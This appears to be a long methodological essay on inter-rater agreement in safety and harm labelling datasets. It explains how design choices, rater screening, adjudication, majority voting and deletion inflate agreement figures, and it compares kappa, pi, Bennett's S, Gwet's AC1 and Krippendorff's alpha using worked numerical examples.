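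Kern and colleagues also compared each tweet's majority label across the versions. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha between pairs of versions ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Some of that disagreement would have arisen even with the same layout, because each version had different raters and only three per tweet.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with seven language models as raters. They varied the order of the questions, whether tweets appeared one at a time or in groups of six, and whether the model had to state its confidence. When a model labelled the tweets again under the same design, the median Fleiss's kappa was 0.91. The median Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between a model's labels under different designs, and 0.54 between a model's labels and the human majority label. The share of tweets that received a label varied about twice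 as much across designs for the models as it had for people. A team that tested only one design would have seen the 0.91 but no sign that another reasonable design would change the labels.

Examples in the instructions can have a similar influence. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets that crowdworkers had helped create. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a dominant word pattern, and workers can follow such patterns. This is indirect evidence about safety labels, because it concerns the data that workers produced rather than their judgements of harm. But if most examples of unsafe prompts in a set of guidelines began with "how do I make", raters could easily learn to look for that phrase and would then agree with each other.

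Instructions can also change people's preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short drives by a vehicle in a simple game. One drive might have earned more points so far, while the other consisted of better decisions. People trained to judge by one of these standards followed it closely. Changing only the wording of the question also changed people's choices, although the effect was significant only for some standards and settings. In a follow-up, the training for one of the standards did not carry over to a new task, possibly because the training had tired people out.

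The experimenters wanted to change how people expressed preferences without changing what they valued. Raters trained to use the same standard should also agree more often, so high agreement in preference data may partly result from that training. But choosing between two chatbot responses is a different task from comparing drives in a game, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

### Asking about facts and asking about violations

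Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that asking raters only for facts and letting software apply the rule produces different labels from asking raters whether an item breaks the rule. They invented four simple codes, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 images or texts, and 20 people judged every item under each set of instructions.

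One group never saw the code. They said whether an item had each of the three features, and the experimenters counted a violation if a person said it had any of them. Another group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Since a violation depended entirely on the features, both methods should have given the same result.

The factual questions produced more violations for all four codes, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of individual meals but on only 3.5% of comments. Comments are the items most like those in safety datasets, so the effect on harm labels may be modest.

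The gap remained when Balagopalan and colleagues told the factual group what the features were for, and the order in which people judged the violation and the features made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a mistaken accusation could harm someone.

A safety team could have the same problem. If it asks raters whether a response contains instructions for making a weapon and then applies its policy automatically, it may record more violations than if it asks them whether the response breaks the policy. Agreement could be equally high on both questions, so the team could not detect this difference from the coefficient.

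### Screening raters

Many teams test raters before or during a project and keep only those who give the expected answers. OpenAI, for example, chose the labellers for its early model InstructGPT partly by how well they agreed with its researchers. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had raters sort sentences from models' reasoning into 16 categories, such as acknowledging a risk or adding a warning while still giving harmful information. The researchers gave 12 candidates a test that focused on similar categories and kept the 8 who scored above 60%. Two groups of four then labelled separate sets of sentences, with Fleiss's kappas of 0.74 and 0.80.

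Those figures estimate how well people who pass the test will agree. Including the four rejected candidates might have lowered the figures, because those candidates had not understood the categories or because they drew the lines between categories differently.

A small example shows how much screening raters can contribute to agreement. Suppose 30 of 100 items are violent fiction, 35 are plainly harmful and 35 are plainly harmless. Half of all candidates consider violent fiction unsafe and half consider it safe, but everyone agrees about the other 70 items. Two randomly chosen raters agree on all 100 items if they share a view of violent fiction, which happens half the time, and on 70 items otherwise. Average agreement is therefore 85%, and since half of all labels are "unsafe", Fleiss's kappa is about 0.70.

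Suppose the designers consider violent fiction safe and give candidate raters a ten-question test with a pass mark of eight. Four of the questions are about violent fiction. Those who share the designers' view score ten, and the rest score six and fail. The remaining raters agree on all 100 items, and kappa is 1. This agreement comes from excluding people who disagreed with the designers. The guidelines have not changed, and no rater has learned anything or become more careful.

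A better test would use only the plainly harmful and plainly harmless items. Both camps would pass, and kappa would stay at 0.70, but someone guessing at random would have only about a 5% chance of getting eight right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends test questions with certain answers because a question that divides careful people can't show which raters are guessing. It also recommends that test questions resemble the rest of the data, but questions with certain answers are hard to match to data that is largely ambiguous.

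*Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) identifies three kinds of raters who disagree with the majority about whether a sentence is toxic: spammers, people who make occasional mistakes, and people who interpret the sentence differently. It recommends removing the first two groups and keeping the third, but a filter based only on agreement with the majority cannot distinguish between the three.

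Training raters until they match the designers can have the same effect as screening them. For *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), three professional raters labelled 100 samples per category and discussed ambiguous ones with the researchers. They repeated this for three rounds, until agreement was sufficient, before starting the full task.

### When consistency is the goal

A company enforcing a policy has good reasons to do much of this. Its users should not get different decisions on the same post because different raters handled it, and Berlin and Swanda point out that customers switch off a filter that blocks too many legitimate conversations. Consistent enforcement requires someone to rule on the difficult cases, and may require the company to reject raters who cannot or will not apply those rulings. High agreement is then the right target, and a low figure is a reason to improve the guidelines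 or the training.

Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the chosen standard visible, so people can challenge it. This only works if the guidelines are published. In 2021, a whistleblower rather than the company shared the 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators used.

It is a mistake to present agreement on how a rule applies as public consensus about harm. Researchers who obtained the 0.78 could fairly report that raters agreed on which posts met the criteria. If they instead reported that people agree on which posts are hateful, a company might expect its users to accept the filter's decisions. But when Röttger and colleagues asked people for their own opinions of the same posts, two people disagreed on one post in four.

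## What happens to the number when disagreements are discussed, adjudicated or removed?

After raters finish, some items still have conflicting labels, and most datasets need a single label for each item. Teams usually have the raters talk until they agree, ask a senior person to decide, use the most common label, or delete raters, labels or items. Each of these methods leaves fewer disagreements in the data, so an agreement coefficient calculated afterwards will usually be higher, even if a new group of raters would agree no better than the first.

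| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | Agreement the team can still report honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Separate labels that conflict on some items | Shared labels and perhaps some unresolved items | Between the labels as they stood before discussion |
| Senior ruling | Conflicting labels | One person's or panel's decision | Between the original labels, and between two adjudicators ruling separately on the same cases |
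| Majority vote | Three or more labels per item | The commonest label | Among all the original labels, and between the majority labels of two separate panels |
| Deletion | The full set of labels | A smaller set with fewer conflicts | On the full set, before deletion |

### Discussion until the raters agree

In *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013) report agreement before and after coders discussed their disagreements. They developed 60 codes for interviews with staff at think tanks and government research units. A professor marked and coded passages in a transcript, and his undergraduate assistant then coded the same passages separately. After several rounds of revising the codes, the two coders agreed 54% of the time over all codes and 65% over the nine main ones. Discussing their disagreements raised these figures to 96% and 97%. Campbell and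 colleagues distinguish the earlier figures, which they call reliability, from the later ones, which they call agreement. They also cite a study in which negotiation raised agreement from 43% to 80%.

The pair resolved 91% of their disagreements, and the assistant deferred to the professor in 69% of those cases. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the professor's coding was correct 87% of the time and the assistant's 75%. These percentages are consistent with the results for the main codes, on which the two agreed 65% of the time at first and then settled another 32%, mostly in the professor's favour. But "correct" means only that a code matched the negotiated result. If the assistant had always given way out of politeness, the same calculation would have put the professor at 97% and the assistant at 65%.

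Campbell and colleagues discussed whether the professor's authority had distorted the results and decided that it had not distorted them much, since the professor gave way nearly a third of the time and 9% of the disagreements stayed unresolved. That is some evidence, although an assistant may not be candid about this with his employer. Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, writes that people also concede because they feel they owe the other person a concession or because the project has a deadline.

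The professor then applied the codes that needed expertise to all 101 transcripts by himself. Campbell and colleagues argue that equally knowledgeable coders would largely have matched him. They could be right, because the student's inexperience probably caused some of the original disagreement, but only a second expert working separately could have tested this.

### Does discussion make labels more accurate?

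When raters discuss their disagreements until they settle on one label for every item, agreement rises to 100%, but the accuracy of the final labels depends on which rater prevails. Two raters who each label 80% of yes/no items correctly, with independent mistakes, are both right on 64% of items, both wrong on 4% and split on the other 32%. If the rater who was right prevails on three quarters of the split items, accuracy rises to 88%. If the two prevail equally often, accuracy stays at 80%, and if the rater who was wrong prevails on three quarters, it falls to 72%.

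Discussion between a senior and a junior rater may add nothing. Suppose the senior is right on 90% of items and the junior on 70%. If the junior always defers, the final labels are 90% accurate, the same as using the senior alone. If the two always settle on the right answer when either of them has it, accuracy reaches 97%, but this requires the senior to give way on the 7% of items where only the junior was right.

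To find out which of these is happening, a team could include items whose correct label is known from other evidence, save each rater's answer before and after discussion, and count how often raters moved towards the correct label and how often away from it. It could also have raters argue anonymously in writing. If the senior rater then wins fewer arguments, the others were probably deferring to rank some of the time.

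Some disagreements have no right answer for a discussion to find. Two doctors who read a scan differently may agree at once if one of them overlooked an image, but not if the image is too blurred to read. Other disputes come from the guidelines. In *Reflective Computing* (2026), a literature review, two coders compared their scores and found four systematic disagreements about matters the codebook had left open. They needed a new rule to settle these, which future raters can follow if the team writes it down. When neither more attention nor a new rule settles a case, forcing the raters to choose hides a disagreement that another group would probably have too. Teams should therefore record why each dispute arose and let raters leave some unresolved, as Campbell and colleagues did.

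### The same items or new ones

Discussion can also improve the labels people give later, and a team can test this by having the same people label new items. For *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web* (2022), ten annotators labelled three successive batches of 50 documents. After each batch, they discussed their disagreements and the team revised the guidelines. Fleiss's kappa was 0.67 for the first batch, 0.72 for the second and 0.88 for the third. Every batch was new, so the 0.88 does not come from raters re-entering labels they had already negotiated. The last batch may have been easier, but the rise is reasonable evidence that these ten people had learned to label documents the same way.

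*Neural Approaches to Entity-Centric Information Extraction* (2023) describes a weaker test. A second expert annotated 100 news articles from scratch, and the team used the comparison to decide which parts of the dataset to revise. The team then remeasured agreement on the same 100 articles, and every kappa was above 0.85. The team acknowledges reusing the articles but argues that the revisions helped the whole dataset, because the categories under review accounted for more than 99.4% of all annotations. That makes a general improvement plausible, but other articles could raise problems that these 100 did not.

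Another drawback of relabelling items chosen because raters disagreed is that agreement tends to rise anyway, since large differences are partly due to chance and seldom recur on the same items. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored texts for subjectivity, and two of them later rescored a subset that included texts with very large differences. In the first round, no correlation between annotators on that subset exceeded 0.24. In the second, the two annotators' scores correlated at 0.68, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's old and new scores. Some of this rise was to be expected whatever the annotators did between rounds.

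Even annotators who agree on new items may not agree with a new annotator. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators judged whether texts contained stigma and reached 0.62 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected coefficient. In the next round, a newcomer worked with two annotators from the earlier rounds, and the coefficient fell to 0.22. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of items, while the other two found it in 30% and 25%. With only one newcomer, it is unclear whether this person was unusual or the others shared a standard that the guidelines did not convey. Neither possibility would have been apparent from the experienced annotators' coefficient alone.

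A project can also check for later drift. In *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (Minish, Galster and Gilson, 2026), three people marked eight features in students' writing, such as whether a student considered someone else's perspective. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 across the features. The annotators then settled every dispute and refined the guidelines, and in a second round alpha ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. Later, while the annotators were labelling separate sets of responses, the first author relabelled one response in five, and alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. This last check is good evidence that the training lasted, at least for people who took part in the discussions.

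### A ruling by a senior rater

When an adjudicator settles disagreements, the raters don't have to persuade each other, but the final labels depend heavily on one person. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), two coders separately scored 981 online listings for paid tasks from 0 to 5. They gave the same score to 81.8% of the listings, and their weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.90. An adjudicator who could see both coders' answers still resolved 873 of the listings, or 89%. These included listings that a coder had flagged or marked unclear and listings whose labels differed from those of an earlier coding round. The 0.90 is a valid measure of agreement between the two coders, but it does not measure how consistently adjudicators would decide those 873 listings. To measure that, the team would need a second adjudicator to rule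 separately on a sample of them.

Some teams compare the raters with the adjudicated labels instead of with each other, which makes agreement look higher than it was. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of items, with both labels equally common, so that Cohen's kappa is 0.40. An adjudicator settles the other 30% and sides with each rater half the time, as random rulings would on average. Each rater then matches the final labels on 70% + 15% = 85% of items, and kappa rises to 0.70.

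Adjudicating only the disagreements also leaves the raters' shared mistakes in place. If a perfect adjudicator settled the disagreements between the two raters who were each right on 80% of items, accuracy would rise to 96%, and the remaining 4% would be items on which both raters had made the same mistake. Many more mistakes would remain if the raters had misunderstood a rule in the same way. A team can estimate how many shared mistakes remain by sending the adjudicator a random sample of the items on which the raters agreed.

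In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for such mistakes. Their safety dataset covers requests and answers that may involve images. Two annotators from a pool of five labelled each case as allow, warn, review or refuse, without seeing each other's decision or any model's. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.755. A model then assessed every case separately. The team sent the 4,032 cases on which the humans had disagreed to adjudication, along with another 932 on which the humans had agreed but the model had disagreed with them, for a total of 4,964.

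For each disputed case, a sixth person and a second language model proposed labels. The three annotators who had not labelled the case before then voted between the two proposals without knowing who had written which, so they could not favour the human or the model by name.

The 932 cases are only about 4% of those on which the humans had agreed, and reviewing them could well have caught real errors. But a label the humans agreed on was reviewed only if the model disagreed with it, so any mistake the model shared with both humans stayed in the data. If the panel often overturned the humans, the final labels would be closer to that model's judgements than the original ones were, and tests against them might overstate the performance of models that judge similarly. The kappa of 0.755 is unaffected because He and colleagues calculated it from the labels given before adjudication.

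### Majority vote

Voting needs no meeting and gives every rater an equal say. It works well when every item has a correct label and raters make independent mistakes. Three raters who are each right 80% of the time will produce a correct majority on 89.6% of yes/no items. Voting works less well when raters are giving opinions. If 60% of people consider a joke harmful, a panel of three will call it harmful 65% of the time. When it does, the joke gets the same label as one that everyone finds harmful.

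Majority voting cannot improve the reliability of individual raters' labels. Halpin quotes Krippendorff's view that settling disputes this way may reassure a research team but leaves the measured reliability unchanged. The vote leaves only one label per item, so agreement cannot be calculated from the final labels.

Comparing each rater with the majority does not solve this, because the rater's own vote helps decide the majority. Suppose three raters label items by tossing coins. Any two of them agree half the time, but each agrees with the majority three times out of four, since a rater is outvoted only when both of the others choose the opposite label. Cohen's kappa between a rater and the majority label is then 0.50, even though the labels are random. A fair comparison would leave out the rater's own vote or compare the majority labels of two separate panels.

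### Deleting raters, labels or items

Deleting the labels that disagree can produce perfect agreement even when every label is random. Suppose five raters toss coins to decide whether each item is harmful, and the team keeps the three labels most in agreement on every item. At least three of five yes/no labels always match, so agreement rises from 50% to 100%. Both answers remain equally common in the data, so the agreement expected by chance is still 50%, and Fleiss's kappa rises from 0 to 1. A second panel of coin-tossers, filtered in the same way, would also show perfect agreement, but its labels would match the first panel's on only about half the items. The preference datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 used a filter of this kind on real judgments.

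Removing the same raters from the whole dataset has a smaller effect, because a rater is unlikely to be in the majority by luck on every item. If five raters labelled 100 items by tossing a coin, the pair that agreed most, out of the ten possible pairs, would typically match on about 58% of items, for a Cohen's kappa of about 0.15. On 20 items, it would match on about 67%, for a kappa of about 0.34. Selecting raters by agreement is therefore most misleading when the team tests them on few items.

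*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) shows a better use of this calculation. Nine annotators had marked events in medical recordings, and for one way of grouping their marks, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09. The researchers recalculated agreement after removing each possible set of up to seven annotators, and found that dropping two particular annotators raised it markedly. They kept all nine to avoid selection bias, so readers can see how low agreement was and whose labels lowered it most.

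Deleting disagreements raises agreement statistics without changing any of the raters' judgements. In the earlier example, two raters agree on 70 of 100 items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. If the team deletes 15 of the 30 disagreements as too ambiguous, the raters agree on 70 of the remaining 85 items. Percent agreement rises to 82% and kappa to 0.65, provided the remaining disagreements still run equally in both directions. Deleting 23 of the 30 would raise kappa to 0.82. If the team then sends the same raters another 100 items of the same kind, it should expect a kappa of 0.40 again.

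*From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) applied such a filter openly. Nine assessors judged 253 subject lines that language models had written for use in online mental health support. Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.667, the paper's minimum for drawing conclusions, so the researchers raised the level of agreement an item needed to stay in the data. This left 137 subject lines and an alpha of 0.70. They used only these lines in the rest of their analysis, so their comparison of models covers the 54% on which assessors agreed best and may not hold for the others. The filter also removed some rating categories more often than others.

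Removing awkward categories has the same effect. In *Annotating Cognates and Etymological Origin in Turkic Languages* (2015), two annotators identified the source language of about 400 words, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. Kappa rose to 0.92 when the researchers excluded every word that either annotator had marked as inconclusive or as an exception involving several languages. They reported both figures and used the difference to find the part of their scheme that needed work. Quoting only the 0.92 would mean assuming that future annotators will know in advance which words are easy.

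An agreement figure can leave out disagreements even when nobody has deleted any data. In a study by He and colleagues, annotators agreed 91% of the time between "warn" and "review", the two middle labels between "allow" and "refuse". That figure covers only the 5,748 cases in which both annotators chose a middle label, so it excludes those in which only one did. Including those cases brings the total to 9,180, and the annotators gave the same label in 5,230 of them, or 57%. The 91% is evidence that annotators could tell a warning from a request for more information once both had decided that a middle label was right, but not that they could agree on when to choose one.

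A team can also combine filtering with discussion. Suppose two raters disagree on 30 of 100 items, again with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. The team deletes 10 of those items, and the raters resolve 15 of the other 20 through discussion. They now agree on 85 of the 90 remaining items, or 94%, and kappa is about 0.89 if both labels are still equally common. Because the team has removed or resolved most of the disagreements, the original 0.40 is a better guide to how well other annotators would agree.

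A team can legitimately drop corrupted files, duplicates, or raters who fail a check with a clear right answer, as long as it doesn't look at agreement when deciding. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) excluded 6 of their 86 participants for failing a control question. Krippendorff's alpha among the other 80 was only 0.21, and they kept that disagreement in their analysis.

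### Consensus that looks like reliability

A coefficient can also include agreed labels because of how a team keeps its records. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on protecting language models that draw on outside documents. Two annotators coded every paper on 34 fields, and the median kappa was 0.94. Fifteen of those fields held free text, such as the reason for a decision, and had a kappa of 1.00. The survey explains that this value reflects text entered by consensus and is not an independent estimate of reliability. Across the 14 strictly categorical fields, the median kappa was 0.87.

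Even the categorical figures depend on a log of disagreements. Where the log had no entry, Liu and colleagues assumed that both annotators had originally chosen the agreed label. Any disagreement that the annotators settled without logging therefore counts as agreement. For the most important field, the type of protection each paper measured, the reconstructed data give 89.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.87. These estimates are fair only if the log is complete, and are otherwise too high. Software that saved each annotator's original label would have prevented this uncertainty.

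### Why teams should still adjudicate

Discussion and adjudication often improve labels by catching slips, bringing in expertise and exposing gaps in the guidelines. A safety test with one considered label per item may well be more useful than one with two hasty labels that conflict. Halpin suggests having an independent third party who knows both the subject and the method settle disagreements, which should reduce the pressure on junior raters to concede.

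Some qualitative researchers reject agreement as a goal. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers use their own interpretation as the tool for analysis. They compare readings to understand a text better, and support their conclusions with a record of how they reached them. Agreement coefficients and claims that another team would assign the same labels don't fit this approach. Halpin also warns that an agreement statistic risks creating an illusion of rigour when a team wants only to show consistency among its own members.

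Whether to settle a disagreement depends on what the raters are judging. Kraus and Kroll recommend resolving disagreements about observable facts, such as how often a name occurs in a document, and preserving those that come from people's beliefs and experiences, such as whether a remark is sexist. Safety datasets contain both kinds of disagreement. An adjudicator can check whether a response states the dose of a drug. But if raters disagree about whether a joke about religion is offensive, an adjudicator's ruling replaces their range of opinions with one person's opinion.

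The reliability figure has to come from the labels that raters gave independently, before anyone discussed, overruled or deleted them. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) shows how a team can do this and still adjudicate. Two coders work separately, and the team calculates and saves their agreement before adjudication begins. The main coefficient excludes nine pilot texts on which the coders had trained together, because agreement on those is "a property of that discussion". The adjudicator does no coding and settles disputes in random order without seeing the running totals. The adjudicator is also an author who knows the study's hypotheses, so the team publishes its results under each coder's original labels as well, to let readers check whether a finding depends on the rulings.

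Once raters have seen each other's answers, having them label the same items again does not restore their independence. In *Reflective Computing*, the second coder rescored 49 papers from their full text without access to the earlier scores, but had already seen both coders' scores on disputed points during adjudication. The review therefore uses the rescoring to check its sources and takes every reliability estimate from the first round. To estimate reliability, a team that has kept only its final labels would have to draw a new random sample and give it, with the current guidelines, to raters who took no part in the discussions.

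## How much does the choice of coefficient change the answer?

The same safety labels can score 0.31 on one chance-corrected coefficient and 0.96 on another. Most of the common coefficients use the same formula to correct for chance but estimate expected agreement differently. The choice matters a great deal when one label is rare, as "unsafe" often is, and little when raters use each label about equally often.

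### What each coefficient counts as chance

In the table below, K is the number of categories, and p is the share of all the raters' labels that fall in a given category. For Cohen's kappa, a and b are the corresponding shares of rater A's and rater B's labels. Each sum runs over all categories.

| Coefficient | Expected agreement | What labelling by chance would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | 1/K | Raters pick every label equally often |
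| Scott's pi | Sum of p² | Both raters draw labels at random from one shared distribution |
| Cohen's kappa | Sum of a × b | Each rater draws labels at random from their own distribution |
| Fleiss's kappa | Sum of p² | As for Scott's pi, with any number of raters |
| Gwet's AC1 | Sum of p(1 − p), divided by K − 1 | Raters guess on some items only, and then pick every label equally often |

Two raters sorted 100 utterances into statements and requests, and agreed on 70% of them. For these ratings, S is 0.40, pi is 0.34, Cohen's kappa is 0.35 and AC1 is 0.45.

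S depends only on percent agreement and the number of labels offered. With two labels, it equals twice the percent agreement minus one. Some critics therefore deny that it corrects for chance at all, as Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) note in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*. Artstein and Poesio add that a team can raise S by offering labels that nobody uses. If the guidelines for the utterances had listed twelve labels and the raters had still used only two, S would have been 0.67 instead of 0.40. AC1 would have been 0.69 instead of 0.45, since its formula also includes the number of labels. This matters for harm taxonomies, which may have a dozen categories, several of which rarely apply. Papers also report S under other names, including the G-index and, for two labels, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted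 kappa (PABAK).

Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa differ when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose a strict rater calls 70 of 100 responses unsafe, and a lenient rater calls only 30 of those 70 unsafe and none of the others. They agree on 60 responses. Pi pools their labels, which split evenly between safe and unsafe, so expected agreement is 50% and pi is 0.20. Kappa uses each rater's own rates, so expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, and kappa is 0.31. Kappa is higher because its formula treats some disagreement between a strict and a lenient rater as expected.

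Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha for measuring reliability, an argument they credit to Krippendorff. A team wants to know whether other raters would produce the same labels, and they might not, partly because raters differ in strictness. Kappa is useful for judging how far to trust the labels on which two particular raters agree. If an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both recommend a share, their advice is more convincing than the same advice from two optimists. In practice pi and kappa are usually close, and they get closer as the number of raters grows.

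Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi to several raters, despite its name. Artstein and Poesio found that papers claiming to extend Cohen's kappa to several raters often report Fleiss's coefficient instead, so "kappa" alone can be ambiguous.

AC1 defines chance agreement differently. Gwet, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that raters know the right label for some items and guess on the rest. If at least one of two raters guesses between two labels, they match half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the labels. People who guess would use both labels equally often, so a lopsided set of labels suggests that raters rarely guessed. The estimate is 4p(1 − p), where p is one label's share of all ratings. It is 1 when the two labels are equally common and 0 when raters use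 only one. Because guesses match half the time, the expected chance agreement is half the estimate, or 2p(1 − p).

### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of which items they belong to. When all disagreements count equally, alpha is almost the same as Scott's pi or Fleiss's kappa, apart from a correction for small samples. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers agree on six of ten items. Alpha is 0.095 and Scott's pi is 0.048. With 1,000 items the difference would be negligible.

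For two raters, alpha is approximately equal to Cohen's kappa only when the raters use the labels at similar rates. For the strict and lenient raters above, alpha is 0.20 and Cohen's kappa is 0.31. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, however, describes the two coefficients as equivalent for two raters.

Alpha also works when labels are missing, which is common when a project spreads items over many raters. It compares every pair of labels within an item and weights the pairs so that each label counts once, however many people labelled the item. An item with only one label drops out because it has no pairs. Fleiss's kappa, by contrast, requires the same number of labels on every item.

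### Ordered scales

Many projects ask raters for a severity score, say from 1 (harmless) to 4 (extremely harmful). The coefficients described so far count a disagreement between 1 and 2 the same as one between 1 and 4. Weighted coefficients give larger disagreements more weight. Weighted kappa does this for two raters, and alpha does it for any number of raters.

Krippendorff calculates alpha in four ways for a single dataset, in which four observers gave 12 items values from 1 to 5:

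| Type of scale | How a disagreement counts | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Every difference counts the same | 0.743 |
| Ordinal | By how many of the assigned values lie between the two ranks | 0.815 |
| Interval | By the square of the numerical difference | 0.849 |
| Ratio | By the difference relative to the size of the values | 0.797 |

Three quarters of the disagreements in these data were between neighbouring values, so alpha rises when smaller disagreements are given less weight. It rises less on a ratio scale, which treats the gap between 1 and 2 as larger than the gap between 4 and 5.

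Weighting can raise a coefficient only slightly, because it reduces expected disagreement as well as observed disagreement. Artstein and Poesio give an example with three labels in which two raters agree on 88% of items. Giving half of their disagreements half weight reduces observed disagreement from 0.12 to 0.09, but expected disagreement also falls, from about 0.60 to 0.49, so kappa rises only from 0.80 to 0.82.

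The choice of weights can still change the result a lot. Suppose two raters score 100 responses for severity from 1 to 4, and each uses every score 25 times. Whenever one gives a 1 the other gives a 2, and whenever one gives a 3 the other gives a 4. Unweighted kappa is −0.33. Weighted kappa is 0.20 if disagreements are weighted by the distance between scores, and 0.60 if they are weighted by the square of that distance.

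Whether 0.60 is a fair description depends on what the company does with the scores. If it blocks responses scored 3 or higher, the two raters' scores would always lead to the same decision. If it blocks responses scored 2 or higher, their scores would lead to different decisions on half of the responses. A paper that reports a weighted coefficient should therefore state the weights and report agreement on which side of the threshold each response falls.

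### When unsafe responses are rare

Suppose two raters check 1,000 responses. Both call 950 safe and 10 unsafe, and they split on the other 40, each calling 20 of them unsafe. They agree on 96%. Each rater has called 30 responses unsafe, or 3%, so the expected agreement for both pi and kappa is 0.97² + 0.03² = 94.2%. Both coefficients are therefore (0.960 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31. For S, expected agreement is 50% and the coefficient is 0.92. For AC1, expected agreement is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8% and the coefficient is 0.96.

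The first column of the next table shows these results. The second shows raters with the same 96% agreement on a set where half the labels are "unsafe". The third shows two people who each mark a random 3% of responses "unsafe" without reading them.

| | Unsafe is rare | Balanced | Labels at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 950 | 480 | 941 |
| Both say unsafe | 10 | 480 | 1 |
| Raters split | 40 | 40 | 58 |
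| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Bennett's S | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on "unsafe" | 33% | 96% | 3% |
| Agreement on "safe" | 98% | 96% | 97% |

Alpha is 0.31, 0.92 and 0.00, the same as pi. All the coefficients give 0.92 for the balanced set because its expected agreement is 50% under every formula. With two labels, the expected agreements for pi and AC1 always add up to 100%. As one label becomes rarer, expected agreement rises towards 100% for pi and falls towards zero for AC1.

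The last two rows show agreement per class. In the first column, the two raters used the label "unsafe" 60 times in total, and in 20 of those cases the other rater had used it too, so agreement on "unsafe" is 20 / 60 = 33%. Chance would produce 3%, the share of all labels that are "unsafe". The usual correction for chance then gives 0.31, which is Scott's pi. The same calculation for "safe", with 97.9% agreement and 97% expected, also gives 0.31. With two raters and two labels, both classes always give pi, so pi is low here because agreement on each label is not far above chance.

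### Is a low kappa a paradox?

Feinstein and Cicchetti described high agreement with a low kappa as a paradox in 1990, and many statisticians have since treated it as a defect. Gwet illustrates it with two raters who classified 125 people as having or not having a trait. Both raters said that 118 people had it, but they never agreed that someone lacked it. One rater classified two people as lacking the trait, and the other classified five different people that way. Agreement was 94.4%, but Scott's pi was −0.03. Gwet finds that result counterintuitive and expects such raters to be highly reliable. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

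Gwet also argues mathematically that pi and kappa can drop even when the raters haven't changed. If raters are equally good at recognising both classes, and their correct answers are independent, percent agreement stays the same however common the trait is, but pi and kappa drop as the trait becomes very rare or very common.

Artstein and Poesio accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. In their view, reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and when one category is very common, raters can agree often and be right often without doing so. Reliability should then be judged by whether raters agree on the rare category. Artstein and Poesio show that when both labels and disagreements are distributed as in the example above, kappa is approximately the share of items one rater put in the rare category that the other rater also put there.

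Krippendorff has also disputed that these results are paradoxes. He thinks alpha should be zero when people label at random, as it is for the raters in the third column above. Their AC1 is 0.94, almost as high as the AC1 of the raters who read every response. Gwet could answer that his formula assumes people who guess pick both labels equally often, though he concedes that they may not always do so. But a tired safety rater who has seen hundreds of harmless responses is more likely to keep clicking "safe" than to pick both labels equally often.

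Part of the disagreement is about whether reliability belongs to the raters or to the labels. The earlier example of two raters who each make independent mistakes on 10% of items shows the difference once the other coefficients are added:

| | Half the items are harmful | 5% of the items are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Bennett's S | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |
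| Gwet's AC1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Share of "unsafe" labels that are correct | 90% | 32% |

The raters are equally skilled in both columns, and S reflects this. But the labels in the second column are much worse for finding harmful responses, because two thirds of the "unsafe" labels are false alarms. The fall in kappa is a reasonable warning about that dataset, but it doesn't show that the raters became less careful. Comparing the lower kappa with one from a balanced set also wouldn't show which team of raters was better.

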